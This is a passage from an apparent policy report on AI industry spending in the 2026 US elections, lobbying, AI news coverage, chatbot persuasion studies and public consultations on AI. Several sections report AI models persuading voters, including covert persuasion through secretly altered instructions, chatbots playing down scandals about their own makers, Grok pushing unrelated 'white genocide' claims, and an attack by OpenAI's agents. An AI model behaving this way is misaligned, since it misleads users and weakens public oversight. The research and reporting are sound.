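Voters who saw the two main networks' advertisements often could not tell that they had anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found groups with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC running advertisements that did not mention AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's network praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Candidates who win with this kind of help know who paid for the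 advertisements, but they have no mandate from voters on AI.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the elections range from $72 million to $237 million, mainly because some count spending and others count donations. Gage reports $72.3 million in independent expenditures (money spent campaigning for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement) up to November 6. That figure comes from a tracker that uses Federal Election Commission filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a different tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers probably differ in which committees they count as AI groups and how they treat recent spending.

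The trackers can also differ on a single race. Gage notes that Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, came to $3.2 million in official records and $4.8 million in press reports.

The larger figures include money that groups had not spent, or had spent on something else:

- **More than $180 million** is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits with secret donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).
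- **More than $207 million** is the total of industry contributions to 851 federal recipients in Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*. It includes $42 million listed under Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC.
- **More than $237 million** is what 17 committees had raised by June 12, in Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026). They had spent about $54 million of it.

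The two spending totals leave out Meta's state campaigns and any advertising that promotes a policy without asking for a vote. The official filings can also be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

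### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open seat in Congress. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was very likely to win the seat. Leading the Future soon attacked him, claiming in one early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation.

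Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending in support of Bores at $19 million because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety. One of these, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. Bores was almost the only candidate Leading the Future attacked. Citation Needed shows that by July the network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

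Bores finished second on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favoured a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

Leading the Future may have helped to defeat Bores, a prominent critic, but the seat went to someone with much the same AI policy, and the network did not celebrate the result. Its attacks may even have increased his support. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety rules, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. Calvin is hardly neutral, though, and Bores also had millions of dollars of friendly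 advertising.

Public First also failed to get what it wanted, despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to show it could elect a vocal champion of AI regulation.

### The November results

Both networks cut back after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table shows how the networks did in the main races Gage lists.

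| Network | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats and five Republicans | All four Democrats won and four of the Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

Gage credits the populists with eleven victories out of eleven, but only ten candidates lost, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, and his defeat was counted twice.

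These results are weak evidence of how well each network spent its money, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, and almost all the Democrats won while almost all the Republicans lost. The populists mostly opposed Republicans, so their record would probably have been good even if they had spent nothing. The one result that the national swing to Democrats cannot explain is the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. One race is too few to establish that the populists' money caused his defeat.

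Leading the Future's three candidates were all Republicans, so the same caution applies to its losses. But its most expensive general election campaign, in support of Graham, may have hurt her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and the millions the network spent made the nickname easier to believe. Andrews won, though the spending may not be why, since Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Kansas and Texas, where the AI industry had spent much less.

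The network won mostly in safe seats, where it had spent most of its general election money. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How to win 92 percent of your races

A political group can back the winner in nearly all its races by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, which is similar to Leading the Future and shares a spokesman with it, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the safe races from the competitive ones and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

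If Fairshake had chosen its side in those 18 races by tossing a coin, it could have expected to win nine of them. It would still have won 83 of 92 races overall, or 90 percent.

Fairshake's record looks worse when measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to support candidates who lost. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from returning to the Senate, but he won. According to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, this is the most the industry has ever spent on a single race.

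The AI networks' primary records have the same problem. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by early July had won their primaries, and two were still awaiting theirs. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that some of these races were never close. American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, the Texan it had called a MAGA warrior, and he won more than half the vote, enough to avoid a run-off.

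### Whether advertising elects allies

Experiments also suggest that campaign money rarely changes votes in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

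Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. Campaigns changed some votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who might care. Contacting voters long before an election also had an effect, but it faded by election day. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters rather than television, which takes much of a super PAC's money. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising does move some votes, especially in contests below the presidency. The effect of an AI super PAC's advertising in a general election is therefore probably small, but may be more than zero.

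Campaign spending is more likely to sway voters in primaries. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters cannot rely on party loyalty to choose between them, and many know little about them. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures than in general elections. Fairshake's record is consistent with this. It lost three of its four competitive general election races, but of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent in competitive primaries and run-offs, $30.8 million backed winners. The groups may have mostly picked candidates who were already likely to win. They also spent $10.3 million in a failed attempt to defeat Juliana Stratton in Illinois.

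If AI companies attack a candidate for supporting AI regulation, they tell voters that the candidate holds a position most of them share. This helps explain why the companies prefer to talk about other issues.

### Frightening the legislators who remain

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning many races if it convinces them that opposing it is dangerous. Kovacevich thinks campaign spending is partly a signal to other politicians. White made the same point to WYSU about the Bores race, since one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

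Campaigning against one candidate can be a cheap way to deter other legislators. If Leading the Future's $8.1 million campaign against Bores persuaded 40 others not to sponsor an AI bill, it would have cost about $200,000 per legislator. Bores would not have had to lose for this to work, as long as the others wanted to avoid a similar campaign.

The crypto industry seemed to show that this strategy works. Fairshake took credit when Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, and a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, passed in 2025. CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending, but Trump also supported it. The industry was also asking Congress for a framework that would make its products more respectable. That is an easier request than asking Congress to leave a distrusted technology alone.

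Politicians have shown less fear in AI policy. Lasher saw what happened to Bores and still adopted his agenda. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's political committees after November, and White thinks Brown's return has also made Fairshake less intimidating.

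However, these politicians all chose to fight, and nobody can count the legislators who quietly decided against sponsoring a bill because of a threat. Leading the Future still has money and says it will stay active for several election cycles, including 2028, so a legislator in a close primary might reasonably prefer not to become its next target.

### Getting a meeting

Giving to a candidate who is sure to win makes more sense if the donor wants access. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get it. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four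 times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

The experiment is strong evidence because the visitors differed only in how the group described them, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes. It also concerned ordinary donors, who can give money to candidates, while super PACs cannot. Still, a member of Congress who benefited from $500,000 of a super PAC's advertising probably knows who paid for it, and may be at least as willing to return the super PAC's call as a donor's.

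Companies then pay lobbyists to use that access. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to WYSU, which cites the campaign finance group Issue One. That is nearly twice what super PACs seeking lighter AI rules spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle. Only part of the money concerned AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, competition and many other subjects.

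The specialist AI companies spend much less, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic, which favours more regulation, outspent OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. It spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

Lobbying in Brussels is on a similar scale. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor it, calculated in 2025 that technology companies were spending €151 million a year to influence the European Union, about a third more than in 2023. Meta alone spent about €10 million. Spending in state capitals is harder to total because each state keeps its own records under its own rules.

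### What lobbying changed in the texts

Spending figures do not show what companies got for their money, but some changes to AI legislation closely match what companies asked for. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California legislators asking them to change SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. It wanted them to drop the bill's new state agency and narrow the state's power to act before a developer had caused harm. Scott Wiener's amendments in August did both, and he said he had accepted changes the company proposed.

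OpenAI had some success lobbying in Europe. In 2022, it sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not classify them that way, and *Time* magazine, which obtained the paper, found that the text included several changes OpenAI had proposed. Other companies had made similar arguments, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible. Parliament also added separate duties for general-purpose models, which the industry then fought.

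New York is a less certain case. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened it. CNBC attributes the changes to pressure from Hochul but does not say who persuaded her. So the industry already had a law it could accept six months before the primary, in which it spent $8.1 million against one of the law's authors. The campaign could not have changed the law's text, so it makes more sense as a warning to authors of future bills.

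*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the most thorough study of American lobbying, found that companies cannot usually buy the policies they want, despite cases like these. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues asked randomly selected lobbyists which issues they had been working on. They followed 98 of these issues for about four years and compared the resources of the groups on each side. The richer side had only a slight advantage, and on most issues policy did not change.

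Baumgartner and colleagues found that the sides were usually mixed. A wealthy company might join charities and smaller firms in opposing another wealthy company. AI policy increasingly fits this description. They also argued that existing policy already reflects earlier struggles over power, so wealthy interests often need only to prevent change. This makes the finding less reassuring, because a company can benefit from a stalemate.

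Gilens and Page found that interest groups have considerable influence, but they measured which side powerful groups supported, not how much the groups spent. Groups that spend more don't always have more influence, because a united industry that faces little opposition can win cheaply, while one that faces a rich opponent can spend heavily without result.

The status quo favors different companies in Washington than in the states. Rogelberg observes that a slow-moving Congress suits Leading the Future, while a collection of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First. Opponents of regulation have so far avoided a binding federal safety law but have failed to get Congress to override the states. As Baumgartner and colleagues would expect, they have done better at preventing federal action than at obtaining it.

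### Whether safety money corrects the distortion

Some people see Public First as a remedy for the industry's influence. Most Americans want independent safety checks, but few have a reason to pay for a campaign, which is the free-rider problem Olson described. A few rich donors can solve it. Without Public First, Leading the Future could have attacked Bores with little organised reply, and legislators elsewhere might have concluded that AI safety was too dangerous a subject. On this view, the donors' work in AI matters little as long as they pay for something the public already supports.

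The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the same category. It argues that a very small group is using its wealth to dominate the debate about regulating its own products, and that other people's concerns, such as jobs, privacy and nearby data centres, get lost. A company that campaigns for AI safety is unlikely to give these concerns as much weight as voters do, and even less likely to support a moratorium on the data centres it needs.

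Anthropic also has a commercial interest in safety rules, since it already does much of what the proposed laws require. Its concern about safety may still be sincere, and a rule may be good for both the public and Anthropic, but voters cannot easily tell when those interests diverge. This mattered with SB 1047, when the company most associated with safety asked for a weaker version of a bill that would have regulated it. Its requests may have been sensible, and it supported the amended bill more than most of its rivals did.

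Secrecy makes the second view more persuasive. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that Public First Action cannot convincingly accuse its rival of hiding its aims while hiding its own donors. Anthropic did disclose its gifts, and its ban on using them for elections is a real but limited restriction. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If a donor gives it another $20 million for education only, the group can move its original education money to elections, doubling its election spending to $40 million.

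The two networks are also closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both told CNBC that they support some regulation. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, would accept federal preemption as part of a comprehensive national law, and Leading the Future accepts the final RAISE Act. They mainly offer politicians a choice between stricter and looser versions of rules that large developers could tolerate. The populist groups offer a different choice but have far less money.

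Both views are partly right. Public First's money makes it harder for opponents of regulation to win by default and brings the contest over safety testing closer to what the public wants. It also gives another AI company and its allies more influence over which safety rules legislators consider. The clearest evidence of independence from Anthropic would be a Public First ally in Congress voting for a popular safety rule that the company opposed.

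## How news coverage and persuasion shape opinion on AI

AI super PACs mostly avoided the subject of AI in their advertisements, so they probably did little to change what voters think about it. News coverage and AI chatbots have more opportunity to change voters' views.

### What the news can change

News coverage can change how important people think an issue is, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. It can also change how people judge the issue, depending on which aspects journalists emphasise. Researchers call this second effect framing.

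Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder ran the classic agenda-setting experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, in the early 1980s. They had residents watch television news for several days, after secretly adding stories about weak military defences for some viewers and about pollution for others. Each group came to rate the problem covered in its added stories as more important. Extra stories about inflation had no such effect, probably because viewers already considered it very serious.

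In a 1997 study of framing, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally covered as a matter of free speech were more willing to let the Klan hold one than those who saw a report emphasising the risk of disorder.

Agenda-setting could matter more for AI safety, because most people already want safety rules but few choose candidates based on them. Framing could affect which rules people ask for. Journalists might present the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a crime, a defective product or a failure of regulation, and each framing suggests a different law.

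### What AI coverage looks like

In *The Many Morals of AI*, the newest large study of AI news, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models identify the moral of each story, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. North American articles put more emphasis on scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed than articles from elsewhere did, and less on progress and cooperation.

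Piper and Pearman found that North American outlets covered AI less negatively than other subjects. About 33 percent of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of their other articles. News organisations compete for attention and alarming stories attract it, but this comparison suggests that the pressure to alarm readers does not affect AI coverage more than other coverage. In the other regions studied, 13 to 15 percent of AI articles were negative.

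North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. This suggests that most of the difference comes from a general habit of negative reporting, although the adjustment may go too far, since a story that warns about AI is negative partly because of its warning. The study did not test whether readers' demand for drama caused this habit. Its coverage also ends in September 2024, before most of the disputes over data centres and state laws.

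Coverage may affect opinion differently where the government influences the press. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism but almost no mention of risk. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation. But China differs from other countries in many ways besides its news, so the comparison can't show that coverage caused the respondents' views.

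### Company announcements and access

Reporters also depend on AI companies for news. A product launch provides a ready-made story, and a reporter who offends a company may lose interviews. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

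That is good evidence that companies influenced which AI stories British outlets covered, but it dates from 2018, long before ChatGPT. Large companies still receive much of the attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that OpenAI received 22 percent of coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Neither count shows whether the coverage was favourable or whether reporters soften their criticism to keep access.

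### Money from AI companies, and from their critics

Many publishers now earn money from the AI companies their reporters cover, through licensing deals that let those companies use their articles, for example to train models or answer users' questions. Press Gazette counts around 40 deals by OpenAI, mostly with large English-language publishers. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI, which gives it a financial interest opposed to OpenAI's.

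OpenAI has also paid for reporting more directly. In 2025 it agreed to fund four of Axios' local newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes further grants, software credits and training for local newspapers.

The conflict of interest is a reason to suspect bias, but no published study seems to have tested whether this money changes coverage. A researcher could compare how a publisher wrote about OpenAI before and after its deal, using publishers without deals as a control.

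Philanthropists worried about AI risk also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms including Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. In late 2025 one of its fellows reported for NBC News that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) recounts in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained to NBC because one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure.

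Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani adds that some of the fellows' stories have been positive about AI. No one has measured the programme's effect on coverage. Even if every story were fair, the programme could set the agenda, because a newsroom with an extra AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. OpenAI's local news grants could also produce reporting that would not otherwise exist, though most of it would be about subjects other than AI. Some publishers receive money from both sides. Vox Media, which owns The Verge, for example, has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

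### How a scandal makes an issue public

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals often attract the public attention that ends quiet politics. Many people already feel that governments serve large companies instead of them, but ordinary polls and elections do little to express this "latent opinion". A scandal reduces a complicated subject to a simple story of wrongdoing, makes people angry and lets them know that others have heard it too.

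Culpepper and Lee explain to Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that anger doesn't produce a law unless someone has a proposal ready and keeps fighting for it. Their example is Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who was campaigning for a ballot measure on privacy in California when journalists revealed in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. State legislators realised that Mactaggart's measure would probably pass, so they passed their own privacy law, which would be easier for them to amend.

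Technology companies soon tried to weaken the law. Mactaggart responded with a second measure, which about 56 percent of voters approved in 2020. Legislators could amend it only to make it stronger. The companies then promoted weaker laws elsewhere. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote the one Virginia adopted.

Culpepper and Lee also tested how scandals affect opinion, using surveys of nearly 70,000 people. They gave some respondents real news articles about corporate scandals. Across several countries and industries, people who read the articles generally became more supportive of regulating companies than people who did not. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to be especially persuasive, but they added little.

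Scandals are less effective when people disagree about who is to blame. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning outlets such as CNN emphasised weak regulation, while right-leaning outlets such as Fox News emphasised the dishonesty of its founder, a prominent Democratic donor. Audiences tended to explain the collapse the way their outlets did. Framing may be part of the reason, though people also choose outlets that share their views.

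The cases in *Billionaire Backlash* do not show how often scandals work. Lee concedes that their average effect might be small if researchers counted every scandal. In *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, an interview with Gultasli, Culpepper accepts the description of scandals as "temporary punctuations" in a system that business usually dominates.

Culpepper considers AI a good candidate for this kind of backlash, because majorities on the left and right want regulation that politicians have not provided. He thinks the trigger could be an AI failure in defence, or a financial crisis if investors decide AI companies are worth far less than they had believed. He expects major regulation to follow.

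The security breaches of 2026 support only part of this prediction. They put pressure on Trump's hands-off policy, but he responded with a voluntary agreement. Opinion on AI's pace may also be dividing by party, which would make the next scandal more like FTX. The type of scandal matters too, because after a financial crash Congress might regulate how companies borrow and invest without requiring them to test their models.

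### Paying for attention

Campaigners can buy attention rather than wait for a scandal to attract it. In late 2025, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, began a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption. Much issue advertising of this kind never appears in federal election records.

Payments to online influencers are even harder to trace. An influencer's followers may mistake a paid post about AI policy for a personal opinion. Federal consumer rules require influencers to disclose payments for promoting a product, but the Federal Election Commission has declined to require the same for political posts, so there is no reliable total for what either side of the AI debate spends on influencers.

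The effect of this spending is also unknown. Campaigning changes few votes in general elections but more in primaries and on ballot measures, so advertisements about an unfamiliar policy might also have a larger effect. But a small change in opinion would not help the industry much if most people still wanted safety rules. Its advertising may be more useful for persuading legislators that the public supports preemption.

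### How persuasive chatbots are

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. For a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a national election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

The American experiment had 2,306 participants and ran two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was much larger, at about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later,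 according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British participants across 707 political issues. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants agreed with the chatbot's position more than a control group did. The difference was almost 12 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, and between 36 and 42 percent of that effect remained a month later.

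The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point.

Overall, 81 percent of these claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 16 points, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

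Extra training also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the leading companies would therefore not stop a campaign that trained its own model.

Chatbots can now be more persuasive than skilled debaters in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. Its advantage came largely from speed. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching.

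Five to ten months after the conversations, the effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since those who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

### Outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers arranged for people to argue about politics with a chatbot, which few people do on their own. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, according to company figures in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

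Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

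The open conversation raised support for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by about 1 point. The margin of error for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect might have been zero. A more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Four in ten users in that group never saw it mention the topic, even though the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But this does not fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received the message, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, which suggests that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

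Users of the covert chatbot were more likely to consider it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing more customers, at least if they could easily switch.

This is the best evidence so far on everyday use and a strong reason not to apply the laboratory figures to whole electorates. But it tested only one issue and one cautious set of instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it rely on biased sources. Even a small effect could matter at scale. Among 50 million chatbot users who voted, a true effect of one percentage point would change 500,000 opinions.

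### When people learn about AI from AI

Democratic control of AI is harder if companies can use their products to influence the people who are supposed to control them. *Billionaire Backlash* relies on the public learning about corporate wrongdoing, but *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. A person who asks a chatbot about its maker's latest scandal may therefore get a milder account than a newspaper would give, even if nobody at the company intended it.

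Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that developers could also decide which positions their models will argue for. If a widely used model helped people write arguments against a testing law but refused to help the law's supporters, the debate would be unfair even if both sides had equal access to the model. An even-handed model, however, could give a small campaign group some of the research and advocacy that companies buy from lobbyists.

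Outsiders can detect crude manipulation. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the episode quickly became news. Velez and colleagues point out that even subtle persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could find it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for changes in the answers.

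Auditors should also check what chatbots leave out. The experiments measured whether chatbots changed people's opinions, but a company that opposes a popular safety rule may only need people to keep voting on other issues. If a user asked what was at stake in an election, a chatbot could help the company by not mentioning AI.

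## Whether asking the public directly changes AI systems

Governments and companies can ask people what they want from AI without waiting for an election. What they learn depends on how they choose the participants and how long those people have to think. An open call for comments mostly attracts people who already follow the subject. A survey can reach a cross-section of the public but usually records first reactions. Members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue with one another, but assemblies rarely have more than a few hundred members. The answers affect AI only if someone with power over it acts on them.

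### Consultations that few people answer

Governments often consult the public by inviting written comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI. The last column of the table shows the number of comments per capita.

| Country | Subject | Open for comments | Comments | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | 510 | About 19 |
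| Colombia | A national plan for ethical AI | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | 73 | About 1.4 |
| United States | AI models that anyone can download | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | 326 | About 1 |

Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. More than half of the 73 respondents were academics. The ministry published the final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the plan does not show which ones.

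The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. It publicised the consultation mainly through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. That July it recommended against restricting downloadable models for now, which would have pleased the many anonymous commenters who favoured open AI. The agency did not explain how the comments had affected its report, so it might have made the same recommendation without them.

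Australia's government made more effort. It held roundtables and an online town hall, with a total attendance of 549, and published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. The consultation coincided with an official report on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more eager to comment.

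They conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was "responsive", because none really changed its policies. The judgement seems harsh on Australia, which set up the expert group partly because respondents had asked for specialised oversight. It is also hard to know what a government would have done without the comments. The judgement is easier to defend for Colombia, where officials had less than a week to consider the answers.

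Officials would not necessarily have learned what the public wanted from more comments. A random sample of 1,000 people usually matches the whole population's opinion to within about three percentage points, while a million volunteers could all come from one side of a dispute. Written comments are more useful for finding facts and arguments that officials have missed. A government that wants to know what ordinary people would decide has to choose the participants itself.

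### Citizens chosen by lot

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends. They gave the government recommendations. The panel met too late to influence the main terms of the AI Act, which European negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, but it might still have affected how governments applied the law.

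Taiwan's online assembly had a more concrete result. Fraudsters were using AI to make advertisements in which famous people seemed to recommend investments. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected a group of about 450 volunteers that resembled the population. The volunteers met by video in groups of about ten and supported making online platforms more responsible for the content they carried. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities and disclose AI-generated likenesses of people.

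Fraud was already a major political issue in Taiwan, so legislators might have acted without the assembly. But the ministry asked about a problem it was ready to address, and the government could introduce a bill within months. The law regulates advertising platforms rather than companies that train AI models, most of which are outside Taiwan.

An assembly's advice can also lead to a binding vote. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A country that allows referendums could likewise have an assembly examine an AI law in detail before the whole electorate votes on it.

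### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Online tools can involve more people than an assembly at a lower cost. Polis, which is free, shows participants short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements for others to vote on but cannot reply to one another. This prevents quarrels, but it also keeps people from explaining misunderstandings. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss Uber, and later adopted rules that included points drivers and passengers had agreed on, such as insurance.

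Polis identifies statements that people with different views accept. It first compares everyone's votes and places people who voted alike close together on a map. An algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. The groups depend only on votes, so they may not match political parties, ages or regions.

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

(agree votes + 1) ÷ (votes cast + 2)

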